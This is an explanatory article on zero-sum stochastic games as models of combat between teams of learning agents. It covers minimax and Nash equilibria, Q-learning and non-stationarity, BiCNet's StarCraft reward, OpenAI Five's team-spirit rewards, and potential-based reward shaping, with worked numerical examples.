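# Zero-sum stochastic games as a model of combat between two teams of learning agents

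## The basic concepts of games, states and learning

A zero-sum stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest that runs over many steps. The situation changes with the choices of everyone involved, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field use zero-sum stochastic games to model combat between two teams, such as squads of soldiers in a strategy game or simulated aircraft and vehicles. Each decision-maker on a team is an agent, and all agents on a team receive the same reward. The best-known deep-learning work to model a battle this way is the 2017 BiCNet paper on combat in the video game StarCraft.

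A stochastic game models a battle by combining ideas from two older theories. Opponents choose at the same time, as in game theory, and the consequences of their choices arrive later, as in the theory of Markov decision processes.

### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins Odd's penny if the two pennies match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. The table gives Even's payoff. Odd's payoff is the negative of that, so the two payoffs always add to zero.

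| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even: tails | −1 | +1 |

If Even had to announce a side before Odd chose, Odd would pick the other side and Even would lose a penny. If Odd had to announce first, Even would match that side and win a penny. Choosing second instead of first is therefore worth two pennies, the full difference between the best and worst payoffs in this game.

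Randomising removes that advantage. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, as opposed to a pure strategy, which always picks the same one. Let Even show heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$. Adding up the four cells of the table, each weighted by its probability, gives Even's expected payoff:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) - p(1-q) - (1-p)q = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Now suppose Even announces the probability $p$, but not how the coin will fall. Odd's best reply leaves Even with an expected payoff of $-|2p-1|$, so Even does best by choosing $p = 1/2$, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0. If Odd announces $q$ instead, Even can get $|2q-1|$, so Odd also chooses $1/2$ and holds Even to 0. The order in which the players commit no longer matters, and the result of both calculations, here 0, is the value of the game.

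John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write Even's payoffs as a matrix $A$, and the two mixed strategies as lists of probabilities $x$ and $y$. The minimax theorem is the equation

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top A y.$$

The left side is what the first player can secure by committing first, and the right side is what that player gets by committing last. The left side is never larger than the right, whatever the payoff function, but equality requires further conditions. In von Neumann's case, each player may use any mixture of its actions, and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. Without such conditions, the two sides can differ. For example, if one player picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to maximise $(x-y)^2$ and the other picks $y$ in the same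 range to minimise it, the maximiser gets 0 by going first and 1/4 by going last. The first condition can fail for teams, because agents who randomise independently cannot produce every mixture of the team's joint actions.

A best response to an opponent's strategy is any strategy that earns the most against it. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, Even's best response is to show heads every time, for an average gain of 0.2 pennies a round. If Odd shows heads and tails with equal probability, every strategy earns Even an average of 0, so every strategy is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The only one in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If either player favours one side, the other's best response is a pure strategy, and the first player would then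 want to change as well. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and showed that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players can randomise. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) attributes the concept's standing as game theory's default answer to this result.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its user at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium is a weaker concept in other games. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of two cars at a crossing, each of which can rush or yield. It is an equilibrium for the first car to rush and the second to yield, and so is the reverse. A driver who knows both equilibria still does not know whether to rush or yield. Two soldiers on the same side can have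 this problem when coordinating, even though they want the same thing.

### Markov decision processes

Matching pennies ends after one move, whereas a Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single agent whose actions affect the situations it will face next. An MDP has five parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; a reward $R(s,a)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the history that is relevant to what happens next.

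A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the agent's probability of each action in each state. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the state, not on the time or the history. The agent aims to maximise its expected discounted reward, the average of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over all random outcomes. The factor $\gamma$ can be read as a preference for early rewards. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* treats it as the probability that play continues after the current move, which suits combat well because an engagement may break off at any moment.

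Two functions do most of the work in what follows. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. For the best possible policy they satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

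An agent that knows $Q^*$ needs no further planning. It looks up its state and takes the action with the highest number.

In an invented example, a vehicle far from a target can either fire at once, hitting with probability 0.4, or advance for one step and then fire from nearby, hitting with probability 0.8. A hit earns 1, a miss earns 0, and either one ends the encounter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, firing at once has a Q-value of 0.4 and advancing has $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so the vehicle should advance. If $\gamma$ is below 0.5, it should fire at once, because the encounter will probably break off before the second step.

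The solution involves no randomization. Ding (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Matching pennies required randomization because the opponent stood to profit from predicting the choice.

### Learning the numbers from experience

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can find $V^*$ by value iteration. The computer starts from any guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the equations above, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, twenty-two passes cut the largest error to a tenth of its initial size or less.

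Reinforcement learning is for the case in which the agent does not know these probabilities and has to estimate what it needs by acting. The classic method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent moves one entry of the table a little way towards what it has just seen:

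$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. Suppose the vehicle starts with a table of zeros and $\alpha = 0.1$. On its first run it advances, which leaves the table unchanged, then fires and hits, which raises its estimate for firing from nearby to 0.1. On its second run, advancing leads to a state whose best estimate is now 0.1, so the estimate for advancing rises to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$. The effect of the reward spreads backwards one step at a time. Over many runs the two estimates approach 0.8 and 0.72, though the vehicle never calculates the hit probabilities themselves.

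Ding gives the conditions under which the table is certain to converge to $Q^*$. There must be finitely many states and actions, the rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Convergence also depends on an easily overlooked condition in the definition of an MDP, that $P$ and $R$ stay the same.

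A table is unworkable for a battle with thousands of possible positions per unit. Practical systems replace it with a neural network that estimates Q-values from a description of the state, so that experience in one position carries over to similar ones. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, without deriving the policy from Q-values. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by training a "critic" network to estimate values and using those estimates to adjust an "actor" network that chooses the actions.

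### Stochastic games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, put the two models together. His game had two players with opposed interests, a finite set of situations, and a positive chance of stopping at every step, which plays the part of the discount factor. Solan and Vieille (2015), in their own *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Later authors extended it to any number of players with any mixture of interests. In that general form a stochastic game is a tuple

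$$\langle N,\; S,\; A_1,\dots,A_N,\; P,\; r_1,\dots,r_N,\; \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $N$ is the number of players. A player may be a single agent or, when one commander decides for everybody, a whole team.
- $S$ is the set of states, common to all.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$.
- $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the players take these actions in state $s$.
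- $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ is player $i$'s reward.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as before.

At each step the players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. They receive their rewards, the game moves to a next state drawn according to $P$, and they choose again. A stochastic game with one player is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated game, such as repeated matching pennies. The zero-sum case has two players, with $r_1 = -r_2$ for every state and pair of actions.

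Littman brought the model to machine learning in 1994, forty years after Shapley introduced it. He called it a "Markov game" and presented a version of Q-learning for the zero-sum case. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that he had wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a kind of video game called "sumo", designed by his mentor David Ackley. Many recent papers credit Littman with the model itself, but Albrecht points out in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* that "Markov game" means the same thing as "stochastic game", Shapley's older term.

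Albrecht's other, more substantial complaint is that papers often define the learning problem only by saying that each agent maximises its own expected return. That is enough in an MDP, where a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In a stochastic game, the return also depends on the other agents' policies, so whether a policy is optimal is undefined until those are specified. Albrecht's remedy is to state the goal for all the policies together, for instance as a Nash equilibrium. For zero-sum games, Littman judges each policy by its result against the worst-case opponent. Under that standard, the best policy may have to randomise in some states, as in matching pennies, so that it cannot be "second guessed" by the opponent, in Littman's phrase.

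Discounting also matters more in a stochastic game than in a one-player problem. Littman points out that some stochastic games have no optimal strategies without it, because it is often best to put off a risky action indefinitely, as two cautious armies could if they had no reason to hurry.

### Several learners at once

Suppose every player but one keeps its policy fixed. The remaining player then faces an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities are those of the game, averaged over what the others are likely to do:

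$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{b} \Big[ \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(b_j \mid s) \Big]\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, b),$$

where $b$ runs over every combination of actions that the players other than $i$ could take, and $b_j$ is player $j$'s action in it. The product in brackets is the probability of that combination. The rewards average in the same way. Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, uses exactly this reduction to show that computing a best response amounts to solving an MDP. The methods above therefore apply without change, as long as the others really do stand still.

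If the other agents are learning too, the policies $\pi_j$ in the formula change, and so does $P_i$. This is called non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a stationary environment as one whose transition and reward functions do not change over time. The game as a whole can meet this definition because its rules $P$ are fixed, even though the environment changes from the perspective of a single agent.

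In the vehicle example, suppose the target is now an agent that can hold its position or slip away while the vehicle approaches, and that slipping away ends the encounter with no reward. A shot from afar lands before the target can react, so its chance of success stays at 0.4. While the target always holds, advancing is worth 0.72, and a vehicle trained during that period will have learned this value. If the target then learns to slip away half the time, advancing is worth only 0.36, less than firing at once, but the vehicle's table still contains 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 21 further approaches, on average, for the estimate to fall below 0.4, and by then the target may have changed its behavior again. The shrinking learning rate that secures convergence in an MDP slows this correction further, since the later the target changes its behavior, the less each new failure lowers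 the estimate.

An agent's results can thus deteriorate even though neither its behavior nor the rules have changed, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). Yang and Wang add two practical problems. An agent cannot tell whether a surprising outcome came from its own action or from another agent's exploration, and the stored experience on which most deep-learning systems train goes out of date as soon as the other agents' policies change. Independent learning can still be useful. Yang and Wang cite cases in which agents that ignored one another entirely did surprisingly well, although the theory did not guarantee it.

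They also make a doubtful-looking exception for agents that all share one reward, writing that each can safely pursue its own interest and the environment stays stationary. Such agents have no reason to work against each other, but the formula for $P_i$ contains no rewards, and a teammate's changing policy enters it in the same way as an enemy's. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly lists teammates alongside opponents as a source of the problem. In a battle of five against five, the policies of nine other agents change while each learner trains, and four of those agents are its teammates.

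## Describing a battle as a zero-sum stochastic game

Operations researchers modelled battles as multistage games long before deep learning. Fulkerson and Johnson (1957), in *A Tactical Air Game*, solved a multi-move air war game in which both sides lose aircraft at the same rates. Berkovitz and Dresher (1959), in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, let each side divide its aircraft at every strike among attacking the enemy's air force, defending against such attacks, and supporting troops on the ground. Only ground support adds to the payoff, while the other two tasks affect how many aircraft each side has left for later strikes. In a more abstract version, Dresher and Berkovitz (1960), in *A multimove infinite game with linear payoff*, reduced each side's resources by the amount by which the enemy's attack exceeds that side's defence. In *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in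 Tactical Air War*, where each side has both bombers and fighters, the best plan is to put everything into ground support in the last strikes, presumably because there are no later strikes to save aircraft for. These models already have a changing state and a payoff that builds up from move to move, but each side is a single commander, and the analysts derived the best play mathematically instead of having agents learn it.

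### The BiCNet formulation

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, applied the idea to StarCraft "micromanagement", the moment-to-moment control of individual units in a fight. BiCNet is the neural network that controls one side. They describe a battle between $N$ controlled agents and $M$ enemies by the tuple

$$\langle S,\; \{A_i\}_{i=1}^{N},\; \{B_j\}_{j=1}^{M},\; T,\; \{R_i\}_{i=1}^{N+M} \rangle,$$

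together with a discount factor, which they write as $\lambda$ and which appears below as $\gamma$.

All agents on both sides share the state space $S$. In a battle, a state has to include details such as the position and remaining health of every unit. The first state comes from a probability distribution $p_1$. Basing every agent's decisions on the state assumes that every agent can see the whole battlefield.

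Each controlled agent chooses an action from $A_i$ and each enemy from $B_j$. Peng and colleagues treat the units within a camp as identical, so the controlled agents share one action set $A$ and the enemies share another, $B$. A joint action is then an element of $A^N$ for the controlled side or $B^M$ for the enemy. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, so 20 agents with only ten possible commands each would have $10^{20}$ joint actions. BiCNet avoids listing them by producing three continuous numbers for each agent: a probability of attacking instead of moving, an angle and a distance.

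The transition function $T: S \times A^N \times B^M \to S$ is deterministic, so the same state and joint actions always lead to the same next state. This does not quite fit the action format, because the program uses the first of the three numbers to draw at random whether the agent attacks. This randomness belongs to the transition if the action is defined as the three numbers, and to the policy if it is defined as the resulting command. *FM3Q* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the general form, with random transitions, for two teams.

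For the reward, let $\Delta h_i$ be the health that unit $i$ loses during a step. The controlled team receives the enemy's mean loss minus its own:

$$r(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+M} \Delta h_j \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta h_i .$$

The enemy team receives $-r$.

One of the paper's test battles sets 20 Marines, soldiers with rifles, against 30 Zerglings, small creatures that attack at close range. Suppose that in one step the Marines take 60 health points off the Zerglings in total, and the Zerglings take 50 off the Marines. The Marines' reward is

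$$r = \frac{60}{30} - \frac{50}{20} = 2 - 2.5 = -0.5,$$

and the Zerglings receive $+0.5$. The Marines did more damage than they suffered, but they still get a negative reward, because the formula uses averages. A point of health lost by a Marine counts 1/20 and one lost by a Zergling only 1/30. To break even, the Marines have to do one and a half times as much damage as they take.

The controlled team chooses a policy to maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards, and the enemy chooses one to minimise it. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the team's policy and $\phi$ for those of the enemy's, Peng and colleagues write

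$$Q^*(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \max_\theta \min_\phi Q^*\big(s', a_\theta(s'), b_\phi(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If the state after the step above is worth 4 to the Marines and $\gamma = 0.9$, the step has a Q-value of $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.1$. Losing an exchange can therefore be the right choice if it leads to a good position. The policies in this equation are deterministic, and matching pennies has already shown that the order of the maximum and the minimum can matter in that case. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the enemy's policy fixed, which turns the game into an MDP.

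*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines such games as those in which all agents on a team receive the same reward and the two teams' rewards add to zero. Each team's reward counts once in this sum, however many agents the team has. In the example, 20 Marines each receive $-0.5$ and 30 Zerglings each receive $+0.5$, so the game is zero-sum even though the rewards add to $+5$ over all the agents.

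### A toy battle

A battle of 20 agents against 30 is too large to solve by hand, but a much smaller one can show how each assumption affects the game.

Blue has two agents. Red has one commander, who protects two targets, numbered 1 and 2. At each step, each Blue agent picks a target to fire at, and at the same moment Red's commander picks one target to shield. The rules are as follows:

- If both Blue agents fire at the same target and Red has left it unshielded, Blue wins. Blue receives $+1$, Red receives $-1$, and the battle ends.
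- In every other case, Red destroys Blue with probability 1/2. Blue then receives $-1$, Red receives $+1$, and the battle ends.
- If Blue survives such a failure, neither team receives anything and they play the same step again, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Blue's joint action | Red shields 1 | Red shields 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire at 1 | Blue fails | Blue wins |
| Both fire at 2 | Blue wins | Blue fails |
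| One fires at each | Blue fails | Blue fails |

In the notation of stochastic games, there is one state in which the battle is still going on, and the end of the battle is a second state in which nothing more happens. Let $V$ be Blue's expected discounted reward whenever the battle is still going on. A win is worth 1, and a failure is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times (-1) + \tfrac12 \times 0.9\,V = -0.5 + 0.45\,V.$$

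For example, if Blue's agents always fire at different targets, they fail at every step whatever Red does. Then $V = -0.5 + 0.45V$, which gives $V = -0.5/0.55 \approx -0.91$. This is slightly better than $-1$ because discounting reduces the penalty for a late defeat.

Unlike BiCNet's battle, the toy battle has random transitions, a short list of actions, a single decision-maker for Red, and a reward that depends only on who wins. The rules above leave open the important question of whether Blue's agents can agree on a target in advance.

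### Winning the battle or keeping the most health

Win/loss and health difference are both zero-sum rewards, but they can favour different plans.

Without discounting, BiCNet's rewards over a whole battle add up to the enemy's mean health loss minus the team's own. If health is measured in points, this total can be negative even for a victory. A Marine starts with 40 health points and a Zergling with 35. If 20 Marines kill every Zergling but only one Marine survives, unhurt, their total is $35 - 38 = -3$. If health is instead measured as a fraction of each unit's maximum, the same battle scores $1 - 0.95 = +0.05$, and a side that wipes out the other and has survivors always gets a positive total.

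Even with fractions, the two rewards can rank choices differently when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose Blue can choose between an assault, which often succeeds but always brings heavy losses, and a stand-off at long range, which wins less often but never goes badly wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Assault | Stand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Blue wins | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Health difference after a win | +0.1 | +0.8 |
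| Health difference after a defeat | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Expected health difference | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Expected win/loss reward | +0.2 | −0.2 |

A team that learns from health differences will choose the stand-off, and will lose more battles than it wins.

Discounting can produce the same reversal without any uncertainty, giving a plan that loses the battle a higher score than one that wins it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if Blue destroys half of the enemy's health at once and loses all of its own ten steps later, it scores $0.5 - 0.9^{10} \approx +0.15$. If Blue instead loses 60% of its health at once and wipes out the enemy ten steps later, it scores $-0.6 + 0.9^{10} \approx -0.25$.

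Which reward is better depends on what the battle is for. Only winning matters if the battle decides everything, but if the survivors have to fight again tomorrow, their health matters too, and a victory with heavy losses may be worse than a narrow defeat.

*ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward design for multi-agent learning, proves that two sets of rewards have the same Nash equilibria in a deterministic game if they are "total-order equivalent", meaning that they rank all possible courses of play in the same order. Win/loss and health difference fail this test, because a narrow victory and an easy one are equally good under win/loss but not under health difference. Even rewards that pass the test can have different equilibria if players randomise, because the size of the rewards then matters as well as their order. For example, in a one-step game where Blue's payoffs are 3 and 0 in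 the first row and 1 and 2 in the second, Blue plays the first row with probability 1/4 in equilibrium. Raising the 3 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged but lowers that probability to 1/11.

If only winning matters, the reward can be based on the result alone, but the learner then gets one piece of feedback at the end of a long game. The OpenAI Dota team (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a small experiment with OpenAI Five, its system for the five-against-five video game Dota 2. The team measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. To the researchers' surprise, the system reached 155 with win/loss reward alone, well above a hand-written program at 100. But it needed much more experience than the version with detailed rewards, and it seemed to play the early part of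 the game less well.

### Outcomes that both teams want to avoid

In a zero-sum game, whenever Blue prefers one outcome to another, Red has the opposite preference. If both teams prefer the same outcome in even one pair, the game is not zero-sum.

Mutual destruction is the clearest case of an outcome that a zero-sum reward cannot rank as both sides would. In *A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system*, Shinar, Siegel and Gold (1989) studied duels between two aircraft with similar guided missiles, in which each pilot wants to shoot down the other without being hit. Such a duel can end with one aircraft destroyed, both, or neither. Surely both pilots would rather both survive than both die. If Blue's reward is $u$ when both survive and $v$ when both die, Blue's preference requires $u > v$. Red's rewards are $-u$ and $-v$, so Red's preference requires $-u > -v$, which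 means $u < v$. No zero-sum reward can satisfy both. Without discounting and with health measured as a fraction, BiCNet's reward gives both teams 0 whether everyone dies or nobody fires a shot.

A battle in which one side can retreat may still be zero-sum. This is true of the toy battle if Blue loses 0.3 by withdrawing and Red gains 0.3. The premise fails when a retreat spares both sides losses. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a fight worth $+1$ or $-1$, but each loses 0.4 in casualties whoever wins. Each then expects $-0.4$ from fighting. If Blue gives up the position instead, Blue gets $-0.1$ and Red gets $+0.1$, so both are better off. A real commander in Red's place might leave Blue an escape route for this reason. In a zero-sum model, doing so can never help Red, because an extra option for Blue cannot raise the payoff Red can guarantee.

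Penalties for ammunition, fuel and damage to civilians can also stop the game from being zero-sum. Suppose each team in the toy battle also loses 0.05 of reward per step for the fuel it burns. The two teams' rewards now add to $-0.1$ per step, and both teams have a reason to end the battle quickly. Subtracting a constant from the teams' total rewards does not make the game zero-sum again, because the sum of those totals depends on how long the battle lasts.

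Some models therefore drop the zero-sum assumption. In *Game-theoretic modeling and control of a military air operation* (2001), Blue's aircraft try to destroy a fixed target such as a bridge, and Red defends it with ground troops and air defences. Each side has its own objective function, and the analysis uses the theory of non-zero-sum games. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses individual rewards for simulated dogfights between teams of aircraft. A "commander" policy chooses whether an aircraft should attack, manoeuvre for position or evade. It earns between 1 and 5 for a kill, with the most for a shot from directly behind, and loses 5 if the aircraft crashes or an enemy destroys it. These penalties are sensible for training a pilot, but they make the game non-zero-sum. A kill from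 directly behind gives $+5$ to one side and $-5$ to the other, but a kill from the worst angle gives $+1$ and $-5$. An aircraft that flies into the ground loses 5, with no gain for the other side. The policies that fly the aircraft also lose 0.1 for every shot.

Finally, opposite rewards at every step do not make the game zero-sum if the teams discount the future differently. Suppose Blue's discount factor is 0.9 and Red's is 0.5, and Red can launch a raid that gives it a reward of 1 now and −2 two steps later, with the opposite rewards for Blue. The raid is worth $1 - 0.25 \times 2 = +0.5$ to Red and $-1 + 0.81 \times 2 = +0.62$ to Blue, so both gain from it. With a common factor of 0.9, Red would lose 0.62 and would not launch the raid.

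Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, describe this effect as trading payoffs across time. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* confirms that the payoffs of a repeated zero-sum game typically stop adding to zero when the players have different discount factors. However, players may not be able to make such trades. Carmona and Carvalho (2016), in *Repeated two-person zero-sum games with unequal discounting and private monitoring*, proved that when the same zero-sum game repeats, each player's equilibrium payoff is still its minmax payoff for a single round. A plausible reason is that a trade requires one player to return the favor later, and by then that player has no reason to do so. This result does not obviously carry over to stochastic games, because the state of a battle changes. The raid may leave Red's aircraft out of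 position, and Blue then collects its gain without relying on a promise from Red. The problem disappears if the discount factor stands for the chance that the engagement continues, since that chance is the same for both teams.

### Rewards for individual agents

A team reward makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its own action helped. If 20 Marines fire and the team receives $-0.5$, every Marine gets the same signal, including the ones that did well. Designers therefore often give agents individual rewards, which can break both of Liu and colleagues' conditions.

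Peng and colleagues took this route after setting up the zero-sum game. Each agent $i$ keeps a list $U_i$ of up to $K$ other agents on its side and a list $E_i$ of up to $K$ enemies with which it is currently interacting. The paper prints the local reward as

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{j \in U_i} \Delta h_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|E_i|}\sum_{k \in E_i} \Delta h_k .$$

The signs in this formula are reversed. Since $\Delta h$ is health lost, the formula rewards an agent when its teammates get hurt and punishes it when its enemies do, which is the opposite of the team reward. This is almost certainly a misprint, because agents trained on it would learn to get their own side killed, whereas BiCNet won all 100 test games with 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings.

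Even with the signs corrected, the local rewards do not add to zero. For example, suppose two Blue agents fight two Red agents, and each agent has one name on its list of friends and one on its list of opponents. Both Blue agents fire at the same Red agent, which loses 12 health points, and no other agent is hurt. Each Blue agent receives $+12$. The wounded Red agent receives 0 because its list of friends contains only its unhurt teammate, and that teammate receives $-12$. Blue's total is $+24$ and Red's is $-12$, because the damage counts toward the rewards of two Blue agents but only one Red agent.

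BiCNet trains all its agents to maximise the sum of their local rewards, so they do not openly compete with one another. But maximising that sum can still work against the team's interest, because an agent's loss of health counts once for every teammate that has the agent on its list. If the others move away from an agent under fire, it drops off their lists and the counted loss falls, although the team loses just as much health.

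The OpenAI team also used individual rewards in Dota 2, where each player controls one hero and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. For example, a hero earns 0.006 for each unit of gold gained and loses 1 for dying, while all five heroes on a team receive 5 for winning. With these rewards alone, both teams could do well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, so the gains cancel if both teams collect gold at the same rate.

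To see why this restores the zero-sum property, let $\bar\rho$ be the average raw reward on one team and $\bar\sigma$ the average on the other. After the subtraction, the first team's average is $\bar\rho - \bar\sigma$ and the second's is $\bar\sigma - \bar\rho$, which add to zero whatever the individual rewards were. The ten individual rewards also add to zero because each team has five heroes. If 20 agents fought 30, only the averages would add to zero.

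The subtraction leaves heroes on the same team with different rewards. The designers dealt with this through a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that they called "team spirit". It blends each hero's raw reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho .$$

Blending does not change the team's average, so it can come before or after the subtraction. Suppose a hero earns 2 for a successful attack, the victim loses 1, and the other eight heroes get nothing. The raw averages are 0.4 for the attacker's team and $-0.2$ for the victim's. The final rewards are as follows.

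| Team spirit | Attacker | Each teammate | Victim | Each of the victim's teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.20 | +0.20 | −1.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | +1.72 | +0.32 | −1.16 | −0.46 |
| 0.8 | +0.92 | +0.52 | −0.76 | −0.56 |
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

One team's rewards always add up to $+3$ and the other's to $-3$. Only the last row is a two-team zero-sum game by Liu and colleagues' definition. In the other rows, a hero could still prefer to make an attack itself rather than leave it to a better-placed teammate.

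OpenAI wanted heroes to act for the whole team, but found that a lower team spirit gives clearer feedback early on, when heroes are still learning to fight. In a second training run, called Rerun, team spirit started at 0.3 and began to rise to 0.8 after 13 days. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1, the final setting of OpenAI Five, at which rewards are fully shared, but Rerun reached the older system's skill level before that. Rerun went on to beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games without ever training on fully shared rewards.

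### Reward shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and the rest are an example, and as the assault and the stand-off show, extra rewards can change which plan is best. There is one form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi_i(s)$, called a potential, that says how promising state $s$ looks for player $i$. Each time the game moves from $s$ to $s'$, the player receives an extra

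$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

Over a game that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the discounted extras are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi_i(s_1) - \Phi_i(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi_i(s_2) - \Phi_i(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the potential is zero in every state that ends the game, only $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ remains, which no policy can change. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so a deviation that did not improve the return before still does not improve it.

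Ng, Harada and Russell proved the single-agent version in 1999. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended it to any number of players, showing that the original game and the shaped game have the same Nash equilibria. They also proved that if the extra rewards do not have this form, there is some game in which those rewards change the equilibrium. In their example, a player can reach the final state directly or through a detour. If the original rewards favour the direct route by $\Delta/2$ but the extra rewards favour the detour by $\Delta$, the player switches to the detour. Other forms of shaping may be harmless in a particular game, but nobody can guarantee this without knowing the game.

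The guarantee has several conditions:

- The potential depends on the state alone.
- It is zero in every state that ends the game.
- The shaping term has the same discount factor as the learning problem.

If the players' potentials are not opposite, the rewards no longer add to zero at every step, but each player's return still shifts only by a constant, so the equilibria do not change. However, an algorithm that computes Red's reward as minus Blue's needs opposite potentials.

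BiCNet's reward is close to this form. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the team's mean health minus the enemy's. The reward for a step is then $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is a shaping term without the discount factor and with no win/loss reward underneath. It influences the policy only because it breaks the shaping conditions, since the potential is not zero at the end and the discount factors do not match. To use health only as a guide to winning, a designer would reward the outcome with $+1$ or $-1$, add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and set $\Phi$ to zero once the battle is over. If Blue leads by 0.6 before the last step, that step's shaping term is $-0.6$, which removes the lead from the score. Under this reward, without discounting and with both sides starting at equal health, the assault scores $+0.2$ and the stand-off $-0.2$, the same as under win/loss alone.

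The condition on the discount factor is easy to miss. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a paper on training agents to follow specifications, uses a factor of 1 in the shaping term and 0.95 for learning in most of its experiments. The mismatch is equivalent to correct shaping plus a bonus of $0.05\,\Phi(s')$ at every step, which rewards agents for staying in promising states. The paper acknowledges the violation and reports little practical effect in its own test. Selmonaj and colleagues also leave out the discount factor when they reward an evading aircraft for increasing its distance from the enemy. The resulting bonus for staying far away changes the objective, though it is probably welcome because the policy is meant to keep the aircraft away from the enemy.

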